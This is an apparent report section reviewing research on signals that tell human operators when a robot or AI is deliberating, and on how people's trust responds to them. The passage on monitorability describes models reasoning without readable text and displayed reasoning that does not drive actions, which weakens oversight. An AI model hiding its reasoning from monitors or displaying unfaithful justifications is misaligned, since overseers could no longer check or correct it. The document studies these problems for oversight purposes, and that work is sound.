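### Explanations that slowed experts down

Experience can change whether extra information is worth the attention it takes. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues tested this in the building game Minecraft in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021). A person had to build a house from 89 pieces while a software-controlled teammate gathered materials and made some of the parts.

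Paleja and colleagues compared three displays. One gave no explanation. Another showed short status messages, such as "Chop Birch Wood" for the teammate's action and "Human is Building" for its guess about what the person was doing. The third showed a decision tree, a branching diagram of the rules the teammate was following, with the active branch highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play that stopped every two minutes for questions. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand how the teammate made decisions, but only the decision tree helped them predict what it would do next. The tree would be the better display if understanding were all that mattered.

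The second experiment measured how quickly thirty people built the house with each display in turn. All had at least 20 hours' experience of the game, but their times when building alone fell into two clusters, which the researchers called novices (13 people) and experts (17).

Novices finished significantly faster with the status message than with no explanation. The decision tree gave them no such advantage, and they were significantly slower with it than with the status message. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower still when the display covered the teammate's guesses about them as well as its own rules. The researchers suggest that the experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative teammate would do, so the time they spent reading the display outweighed what they learned from it.

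Yet both novices and experts rated the teammate with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better partner than the one that explained nothing, even though the program was the same in both cases. Designers who relied on these ratings would have chosen a display that didn't help anyone build faster.

These results apply only partly to a deliberation signal. The explanations stayed on screen constantly and described a teammate that followed fixed rules, while a deliberation signal appears only when those rules no longer apply. An expert who can predict the robot's cached behaviour without help may be more easily surprised when the robot departs from it. The experiment also had few people in each group, and the researchers chose how to separate novices from experts after seeing the building times. Still, it supports using a one-line message with an optional fuller version. Experienced operators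 could also turn off routine updates while keeping warnings about unfamiliar situations.

### When many machines meet the same surprise

The calculations so far assume that false alarms and novel events arrive one at a time, but a flood, a radio failure or a power cut can cause the same problem for a whole fleet at once.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes such a case. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis, and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed some answers, which added to congestion.

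According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above usual. The cars wait for an answer before they proceed, so some stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops that the regulator's rules count as lasting two minutes or more and needing outside help, though not all of these involved dark lights. After over 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car continued by itself.

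These were requests for confirmation rather than deliberation signals, but they took up people's attention in the same way. The cars could handle a dark traffic light, but the number of simultaneous requests overwhelmed the system. A detector that assessed each junction separately would have missed the surge. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and is now adjusting them for its current scale.

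The system normally has plenty of spare capacity. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. This February 2026 figure may not match the night of the power cut. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone replies.

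An operator with time to spare can still fall behind when requests arrive together. Suppose one operator looks after 40 machines and each request takes 15 seconds. If every machine asks once an hour at different times, the operator spends ten minutes an hour answering. If all 40 ask at once, the last one waits nearly ten minutes before the operator gets to it, and the average wait is almost five.

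It gets worse if the problem continues. Say each machine meets another dark light five minutes after its last answer. The operator needs ten minutes to get round all 40, so each machine drives for five minutes and then stands still for five. With 20 machines, the operator could just keep up and the machines would hardly wait. Doubling the fleet therefore leaves them stationary half the time, even though the detector and the operator perform as well as before.

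Machines can reduce the load on the person by withdrawing questions they no longer need answered. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several tasks that share one person's attention, with separate penalties for delay, for notifying the person and for the person's answer. If a machine withdraws its question in time, only the notification penalty applies. Suppose noticing a request takes 3 of the 15 seconds and answering it takes the other 12. If 30 of the 40 machines solve the problem themselves and withdraw their questions in time, the person's total time falls from ten minutes to four.

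Grouping messages saves more time. Horvitz and colleagues extend their rule to several messages in one alert, which is worth sending if their combined value outweighs the disruption of reading them together. They warn that adding up the separate values can overestimate the total when the messages cover related content. The operator learns almost nothing new from the fortieth report of a dark light, but it takes as long to read as the first if it arrives separately. The operator might read and answer a single message, "40 machines report dark lights in the same district," in 30 seconds, and the answer could go to all 40 machines.

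Waymo's changes are similar. Its filing describes an internal alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), product director Chinmay Jain says that after a message about the blackout, cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

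A shared answer is safe only for machines that have the same problem. Suppose 40 cars are at junctions where the traffic lights are out, and at one of them a police officer is waving traffic through. Telling all 40 to treat the junction as a four-way stop would be wrong for that car. The grouped message should list any machine whose situation doesn't fit separately, and the operator should deal with it first.

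## Does the displayed reasoning show what drives the action?

A well-timed deliberation signal still misleads the operator if it is false. The robot might display reasoning that has no effect on what it does, and an operator who trusts the display could spend a minute correcting a plan that the robot isn't following. The robot might also deliberate without displaying anything, in which case a rescuer may keep walking a few metres behind because nothing seems to have changed.

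*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of a reasoning trace, the text a model produces as its working. The reasoning is functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that selected the action. In the paper's example, a fallen tree blocks a driverless car's lane. The model writes that the next lane is clear and the dashed line allows it to cross, then changes lane. If that reasoning is faithful, the car should drive straight on when the tree is removed. If it still changes lane, something other than the tree caused the change, however sensible the text was.

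Judging the displayed reasoning by itself doesn't settle whether it drives the action. Foutter and colleagues compared a driving model on 200 scenes before and after a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded good driving. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The later version often predicted the path better even where its reasoning was no better, or was worse.

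### Reasoning that the movement never used

A robot can learn a lot from reasoning text and then move without it. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) shows this with vision-language-action models whose backbone can also write text. The "action expert", the part that produces the movements, gets the backbone's internal numbers through attention, which lets one part of a network use what the network has computed elsewhere. A mask determines which of these numbers the action expert can use.

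For each set of tasks, the researchers trained three versions on the same data:

- Explicit Reasoning writes its reasoning before each sequence of movements, and the action expert can draw on that text.
- TacitVLA learns to write the same text, but the mask stops the action expert from drawing on it.
- No Reasoning never learns to write reasoning.

Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA differ only in that one part of the mask. Both start with images, an instruction and any record of earlier steps. Explicit Reasoning chooses its action from these inputs and the reasoning it writes, while TacitVLA chooses from the inputs alone. If the action needs the written reasoning, TacitVLA should do worse.

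Two of the four benchmarks, RoboMME and RMBench, test memory. For example, the robot might have to press a button a certain number of times, but the camera image doesn't show how many presses it has already made. The reasoning text names the next subtask, and the model adds it to a ledger that it can use later. The other two benchmarks are LIBERO, which tests tabletop tasks, and PhysicalAI-AV, which tests driving. In these two, the text describes the current scene and what to do, and the model discards the text afterward.

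| Benchmark | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA | Explicit Reasoning's latency (ms) | TacitVLA's latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, counting tasks | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% | 220 | 127 |
| RMBench | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% | 236–294 | 169–171 |
| LIBERO-Plus (altered tasks) | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 495 | 147 |
| PhysicalAI-AV, scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 269 | 127 |

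TacitVLA matched Explicit Reasoning on all four. Its latency, the time from observing the scene to having the next movements ready, was up to 3.4 times lower. Learning to write reasoning seems to improve the backbone's internal numbers, and the robot keeps that benefit when its movements no longer use the text.

Explicit Reasoning has to finish writing before it can move, so its latency is T_action + T_reason, the time to compute the action plus the time to produce the reasoning. TacitVLA writes its ledger entries while the robot is already moving. Its latency on the memory tasks is

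T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec)

where T_exec is how long the current movements take. On the counting tasks, the action takes 127 milliseconds to compute, the text takes 93 and the movements take 800. The text is ready long before the robot needs it, so the latency stays at 127. If the text took 1,000 milliseconds, the robot would have to wait for the extra 200 and the latency would rise to 327. On LIBERO and in driving, no later movement needs the text, so TacitVLA doesn't write any.

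A sentence that can't affect the current movement may still affect the next one. On the button-pressing task, No Reasoning succeeded only 7.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for TacitVLA, because only the ledger recorded the count. In driving, Explicit Reasoning caused collisions in 5.5% of scenes, compared with 6.7% for TacitVLA and 6.9% for No Reasoning, and it drove further between collisions or departures from the road. These differences are small, but they leave open whether using the text improves safety.

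Lu and colleagues suggest that TacitVLA could write its reasoning during the movement to help people interpret it, though they leave this to future work. In the tunnel, such a robot could reverse while its screen read "slab may fall, taking side passage", even though that sentence played no part in producing the movement. Because the same backbone produces the sentence from the same images, the sentence would probably fit the movement well in familiar scenes. But the two might not match at the slab, because the backbone may have learned from ordinary text that hanging concrete is dangerous, while the action expert has learned only from rubble on the floor. The screen could then show a sound argument for reversing while the robot steered for the gap.

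The experiment shows that these tasks could be done as well without the reasoning text, so good performance is no evidence that a robot is using the reasoning it displays. The experiment doesn't rule out that Explicit Reasoning uses its text.

### Planning that leaves no text

A robot can also plan without writing anything a teammate could read. In Huang, Man and colleagues' *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026), a teacher model learns to reason in about 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. A student model then learns to compress that reasoning into six internal vectors (lists of numbers), from which it produces five points along the path the robot's gripper should follow. A separate action model uses this plan to move the robot.

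This cut latency by up to 89.3% compared with an earlier model that reasons in text. Success rates on a set of two-armed tasks were also slightly higher, averaging 65.7% in the easy setting and 26.4% in the hard one, compared with 62.4% and 24.7% for a model that reasons in text.

Engineers can add a "verbalizer", a small language model that translates the six vectors into sentences. It helps train the student, but the robot can act without it. Because its sentences depend on the vectors, they are more closely linked to the robot's planning than text that TacitVLA wrote during a movement would be. However, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer can produce plausible but inaccurate descriptions. A mistake in the description doesn't affect the movement, so an operator who sees the robot move well can't conclude that the description was right.

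The model plans one path, and nothing in the design shows it weighing that path against others, so it would go too far to call this hidden deliberation. But a system that did compare several paths could do so in the same kind of internal numbers, with no text and hardly any pause. The operator would then see the robot at the slab behave exactly as if it were using a stored response.

### Hard problems without written working

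Language models can do more and more without writing down their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests the most advanced models before their release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

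In one test, without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Models tested earlier could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are for a person, not how long the model worked on them.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability more broadly. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) The researchers gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding and the use of software tools. They prevented each model from writing reasoning before its answer, and estimated how long a person would need to answer the same question. They treat the result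 as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for what goes with this ability in OpenAI's models. One factor is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives them 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training were better at reasoning without text, and some changes of architecture improved this further. The researchers call the ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect reasoning traces to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.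 draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated. That is awkward, because predicting text better is also a large part of what makes models more capable.

Written reasoning is still worth reading. In OpenAI's December 2025 evaluation, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitoring models' reasoning was much more effective in almost every setting than monitoring only their actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. For an AI teammate, that would mean trading a longer wait or more computation for more informative reasoning.

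The maths results show what models can do when researchers stop them from writing, which may differ from what they do in normal use. A model that solves a problem without written working might also have recognised the type of problem rather than compared several options. But a designer can no longer assume that a language model is using cached behaviour just because it has written nothing.

### Messages from the switch and counts of computation

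The component that starts deliberation could send the signal, so that it doesn't depend on the model's description of its reasoning. Some routers and supervisors already switch explicitly to deliberation, but using that switch to inform a human teammate is still a proposal.

This would show that a slower process had started, but not that its result controlled the action. In a system like TacitVLA, software could truthfully announce that the model was writing its reasoning, even though the current movement wouldn't use that reasoning. To show what controlled the action, the robot could send a second message when the planner's output reaches the motors, or when time runs out and the stored response takes over. The method would still miss planning inside a network that has no switch, such as Fast-ThinkAct.

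Another proposal is to report how much computation the system used. Some AI companies already publish part of this information for other purposes. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues features that could help people oversee AI models in use, notes that OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens but shows only summaries of the reasoning. With Anthropic's adaptive setting, the model determines whether and how much it thinks for each request, and outsiders can't predict exactly when it will think. Some Anthropic models omit the thinking text by default.

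The number of reasoning tokens is easy to log, and it could help an operator who knows what is normal. If the robot usually uses 20 tokens at an obstacle and uses 400 at the slab, something has changed. But the count doesn't show what the robot used them for. It could use all 400 to describe dust in the air, or to compare the gap with the side passage. A count of text would also miss most of what Fast-ThinkAct does, because it replaces about 250 tokens with six vectors.

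### Checking that the words match the movement

*Do What You Say* (2025) describes how a robot's written plan can differ from the physical outcome of its movements, and presents a check that compares the two while the robot is running. In the tunnel, such a check should catch a robot that displays "reversing to side passage" but drives forwards.

Foutter and colleagues go further and check five links between the scene, a driving model's reasoning and its path. The description must fit the scene, the justification must follow from the description, the chosen manoeuvre must follow from the justification, and the path must fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. A trace passes only if all five links hold. They trained a critic called Pinocchio to score these links and used its scores as a reward to train a driving model. By this measure, the model's reasoning was 4% more faithful than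 that of a model trained with the leading existing method.

Foutter and colleagues show that passing the check is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't prove it. The check would catch a justification that is inconsistent with the model's chosen path, but a model could choose its path some other way, write a consistent justification afterward, and still pass.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried a related approach with language models. They rewarded reasoning text for carrying information about the model's own output:

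information = (uncertainty about the output) − (uncertainty left after reading the text)

A vague sentence that appeared before every action would carry no information. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Here too, text can predict an action without causing it.

### Altering the reasoning

A more direct test of cause is to overwrite the reasoning and see whether the action changes. At the slab, engineers could keep the camera image fixed and calculate

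effect = P(robot reverses, given the text "reverse") − P(robot reverses, given the text "drive under")

If the robot reverses 90% of the time with the first text and 10% with the other, the effect is 0.8, so the text strongly influences the choice. If it reverses 90% of the time with either text, the effect is zero and the displayed reasoning makes no difference to that choice.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning before each short sequence of movements. They used ten simulated tabletop tasks in a single scene, so the picture alone didn't show which task the robot had to do. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. When they changed "stove" to "cream cheese box" in the reasoning, for example, the robot picked up the box, although the instruction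 was still to turn on the stove.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success compared with unaltered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong object | 20.8 points lower |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 85.8 points lower |
| Wrong object | Correct | 38.0 points lower |

When the robot was given a wrong instruction, restoring the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points, more than half of what it had lost, so the text clearly helped to drive the action. The text also gives people a way to correct a robot. Trinh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with another model in which rewriting the reasoning according to human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. However, wrong reasoning did harm mainly in tasks where only language specified the goal, and the text mattered less where the scene itself made the task clear.

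*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for the same model. The researchers made finer edits to the reasoning, such as changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding" or "grasp" to "release". They also replaced the reasoning with gibberish or removed it. Changing the action word altered the gripper command in 18.8% of the edited sequences, but the average approach changed by only 0.1 millimetres. The edits did not move the action in the intended direction, and the researchers detected no gain in success specific to corrected reasoning.

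The two results may be compatible if the model uses its text mainly to identify the object and much less to decide how to move. Other models may behave differently. Trinh and colleagues cite a study in which a model called GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task described in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the instructed one. Engineers therefore have to test each model separately, preferably in situations like those it will meet.

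Testers also have to look at how the action changes. Gibberish could disrupt a robot simply because its training contained nothing similar, so the disruption would show little about whether the robot acts on the meaning of its reasoning. Comparing two fluent texts that call for different actions avoids this problem. The test should run over several movements, since a ledger entry may take effect only later. It can't detect planning that never appears as text.

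### Changing the goal

The remaining test changes the goal the robot should pursue without editing the reasoning. It is like making a rat's food worthless and checking whether the rat still presses the lever.

Trinh and colleagues' altered instructions come close, and they had a large effect on behaviour. But following a new instruction doesn't require deliberation, because a robot can learn a stored response to each instruction. A stricter test would keep the instruction the same and change the value of an outcome, for example by having the operator radio that another crew has already searched the next bay. None of these robot studies did that, so it remains a proposed way to check a deliberation signal.

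Foutter and colleagues used image-editing software to create rare driving scenes, then measured how much the model's justifications and actions changed in response. The model trained with Pinocchio was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model. This is useful evidence about whether a system responds to what matters, but it doesn't show that the system is reasoning afresh, since a system can also react to a tree in the road with a cached response.

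A good test needs news that makes another option better and that the robot has no learned response to. If the operator reports a small delay in the side passage, a robot that is deliberating may still reverse, because that is still the best option. A report that the passage has flooded should change the robot's plan, but the change might come from a stored rule about water. Engineers would have to repeat the test many times before a mission, because one change of course at the slab could be a coincidence.

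## How do people react when they see a machine thinking?

Even if the robot's message is true, the operator may react to it in the wrong way. An operator who hears that the robot is comparing options at the slab might decide to check its plan, but might also conclude that the robot is being careful and check less.

To tell which happens, researchers have to measure more than trust. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a choice, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains, so people can report the same trust as before and still follow a machine more often. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and checking it when it is not. A simple measure is

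gap = P(person accepts the advice, given that it is right) − P(person accepts the advice, given that it is wrong)

If a display makes people accept both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, they rely on the machine more but are no better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots and other advisers, so it applies to a robot's deliberation signal only by analogy.

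### Reasoning that crowds out what people know

In Chen and colleagues' experiment on displayed reasoning and private knowledge, 752 participants acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions and then predicted the right decision for 40 new candidates. A formula set the correct answers from three ratings: education (weight 1), experience (1.2) and personality fit (1.5).

For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw only education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. For each candidate, participants made their own choice, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. Other participants saw either brief reasoning or longer reasoning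 that reached the same recommendation in three ways.

| What people saw | Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | Agreement when people knew more | Accuracy gained from knowing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinner only | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Longer reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Everyone became more accurate once they had the third rating, but people who saw the AI's reasoning improved less. They knew the AI lacked the most important fact about each candidate, yet they did not reduce their agreement with it as much as the spinner group did. Shortening the reasoning made little difference.

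The lost accuracy is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Each gain is the change in accuracy from the first half of the experiment to the second, and displayed reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half, so those groups started from a higher level. Chen and colleagues designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the third rating and less accurate than people who had it. Agreeing more with the AI should therefore help in the first half and hurt in the second.

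The experiment can't show the effect of announcing that the AI is thinking, because the comparison group also saw the "AI is thinking" spinner. The robot's one-line message, "Comparing options, up to 60 seconds", is closer to that spinner than to either kind of reasoning. The results therefore support saving the full argument for the debrief, but they provide little evidence against the short signal.

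### Thinking with nothing in it

A display can raise trust even if it contains no reasoning about the problem. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) studied 234 people who each told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Two of the three groups saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the advice. The panel described only the chatbot's aims, which were to give expert guidance based on reliable knowledge in one version and to show empathy in the other. The chatbot followed the same instructions when giving advice to all three groups.

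On a 100-point scale of understanding and trust, the chatbot scored 71.6 with the expert version of the panel and 61.7 without a panel. It scored 65.4 with the empathetic version, which was not significantly higher than the score without a panel. Competence ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. One participant felt that the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully", while another was irritated by how long it took.

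Only one of the four questions behind the trust score was about trust; the other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the person. The group with no panel also seems to have had no five-second wait, so the words and the wait could both have contributed to the result. The experiment measured people's impressions, but not whether the advice was good or whether people followed it.

Still, it is a reason to keep praise out of the signal. "Comparing options" describes what the robot is doing. If the signal were "Carefully assessing the safest route using expert rescue data", the operator would learn nothing more about the slab but might think better of the eventual plan.

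### What people read into a wait

A longer wait can also make a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people three writing or advice tasks with a chatbot whose answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The server held the text back, so a longer wait involved no extra thinking. People rated the answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Neither trust ratings nor the way people used the chatbot changed significantly.

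Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the chatbot was thinking or processing. Another 63 said it made little or no difference, and about 14% suspected a technical problem, mostly after the longest waits. A silent wait therefore led some people to believe the chatbot was deliberating when it was not.

Seeing an answer appear as it is written may matter more to people than how long it takes. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. When a question had come up before, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, shown as the model wrote it, and showing a stored one all at once. Across 265 texts that visitors saw in both ways, the same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters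 also called it superficial and incorrect more often when it appeared all at once. But answers that appeared more slowly than usual did not win detectably more votes, and slow first exchanges made visitors less likely to ask another question.

Visitors preferred the same stored answers when they looked fresh, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone designing a deliberation signal. A company could win approval by making its robot appear to deliberate before every stored response, and people could then no longer use the signal to tell whether the robot was reasoning afresh.

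When a machine announces how long it will take, people may trust it less the longer the wait. Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 100 people online to identify emotions in photographs of faces. Each person had a partner they believed to be an AI, a robot or another human. For each of 40 photographs, the partner announced that it would need between 1 and 20 seconds, and the participant decided who should answer. Longer waits went with much lower trust and reliance, with standardised coefficients of −0.73 and −0.72 (zero would mean no relationship). The researchers then repeated the task face to face with a talking robot and 19 students, and analysed the results from 17 of them. The relationships were weaker, with coefficients of −0.26 for trust and −0.39 for reliance.

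Participants never saw their partner's answers, so they had little except the wait to judge it by. Choosing the partner also meant waiting, so some people may have answered for themselves out of impatience. The robot reported only a number of seconds, not that the situation was new or difficult.

One explanation for the conflicting results is that people have different ideas of what should be hard for a machine. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven experiments with 1,928 people. In the first, 304 people imagined that they were university admissions officers receiving predictions about applicants from a colleague or an algorithm. They judged the colleague's slow predictions more accurate than the fast ones, and the algorithm's slow predictions less accurate, though both effects were small.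 People took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases. But they thought prediction was easy for an algorithm, so they didn't take its effort as a sign of accuracy.

By this account, two operators could both judge a robot's plan by how long it took and still react differently. One who thinks any machine should recognise a loose slab at once will be unimpressed by a minute of deliberation, while one who can see why the slab is a hard problem may admire the robot for taking its time.

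Spoken fillers and gestures have similarly mixed effects. According to *Wait for It* (2026), people perceive a virtual agent as thinking if it looks away at the right moments in a conversation. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) cites one study in which fillers suited to the context made an agent seem more competent, and another in which fillers made voice assistants seem less intelligent. For the tunnel, it would matter more whether a filler such as "let me think" made people check the next action than how clever it made the agent seem.

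### A fast and a slow assistant

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to the tunnel operator's. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone flying over a dark landscape. As each object came into view, they had 2.5 seconds to classify it as a target or non-target by pressing a button. A marker around the object turned red or blue to show an AI assistant's opinion. The fast assistant gave its opinion immediately and was right 78% of the time. The slow one took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

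| Operators' accuracy | Fast assistant | Slow assistant |
|---|---|---|
| When the assistant was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| When the assistant was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues suggest that the delay let people form their own view of the object before the assistant could influence them. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from this study because the slow assistant was also more accurate. Accuracy alone would probably have had the opposite effect, since people have more reason to follow an assistant that is usually right.

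The sample is also very small. If the assistants were wrong as often as the researchers intended, each operator saw about 15 errors from the slow assistant, or roughly 255 across the group. The paper describes its six blocks of trials inconsistently, in one place as three with each assistant and in another as three at each level of workload. The researchers simulated teams by combining individual responses. When the assistant was wrong, simulated teams of eight reached 74.1% accuracy with the fast assistant and 100% with the slow one.

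The slow assistant did not deliberate or display any thinking, so if its delay helped, it was because people had time to look for themselves. But looking first does not always stop people from deferring too much. Participants in the hiring experiment made their own decision before every recommendation and still did so.

### More trust where the robot is least tested

Suppose that showing the robot's reasoning leads the operator to accept four more plans in every hundred, about the increase in the second half of the hiring experiment, and that these extra acceptances are spread evenly over the robot's good and bad plans. If the robot is right 95% of the time at ordinary rubble piles, about 0.2 of the four extra plans will be bad. If it is right only half the time at obstacles like the slab, two will be bad, ten times as many. A robot that shows its reasoning only in unfamiliar situations would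 produce all of its extra trust there, so a signal meant to prompt checking could do the most harm where the robot has the least experience.

The extra acceptances may not be spread evenly across the AI's right and wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong, and people's overall accuracy barely changed.

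However, the chatbots in these experiments displayed their thinking every time, so the display could not indicate that a particular case was unusual. The tunnel operator would see the signal rarely and could learn beforehand that it means the AI's record so far is a poor guide to the current situation. Signals in movement might also reduce trust. Bector and colleagues cite a study in which onlookers associated a robot arm's hesitant movements with less competence and a lower chance of success. Extra trust is therefore a real risk for a deliberation signal, but nobody has shown that it happens.

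### Wording, doubt and arguments on both sides

Designers may be able to reduce the risk by changing the text of the message. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable, with the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound, and in the rest the researchers had left out a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also wrote hedged versions, with words like "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones, with words like "definitely" and "clear".

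Of the people who read hedged reasoning, 50.4% reported an error in it, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording. Trust ratings hardly differed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 out of 7. The percentages seem to include people who read sound reasoning, so some reported errors were false alarms. The difference between hedged and neutral wording is also small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore supports removing confident language more than it supports adding hedges.

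People noticed 69% of the contradictions but only 39% of the missing steps. Those who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12, close to the 3.23 from people who had read sound reasoning, while those who spotted one rated it at 1.99. This matters in the tunnel because the most dangerous flaw in the robot's plan might be something it leaves out, such as water rising in the side passage.

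An alternative is to have the machine give arguments against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, split 125 people into five groups of 25 and gave them eight difficult exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. They earned a bonus for judging correctly whether each answer was right. The last column of the table shows the gap defined at the start of this section.

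| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers with a reasoning trace as without any explanation, but the trace helped them recognise right answers. It did as much as the two-sided arguments to widen the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right.

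People who saw the trace rejected fewer right answers. Those who saw arguments on both sides did too, and they also accepted fewer wrong answers, which is more useful if a wrong plan could bring down the roof. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so chance could easily produce a seven-point difference between two groups.

Participants were poor judges of which display helped them. They most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful, although it led them to accept more wrong answers than any other display did. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

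Short warnings may work better than long ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of changing how people use a language model's advice, and a simple disclaimer about relying on it had the clearest benefit. With some of the other methods, people spent much longer reading without making better decisions.

The most encouraging result for the tunnel comes from a drone study. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) tested requests for a drone's controller to take over a decision. In the 13 scenarios left after the researchers removed some problematic ones, people chose correctly 48.7% of the time with a basic request, 56.9% with visual highlighting, and 67.6% with highlighting and a spoken message. They took about three seconds to respond to each type of request, so the better decisions were not slower. These were requests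 for a decision rather than reports of deliberation, but they show that a well-designed message can improve what people do as well as how they feel.

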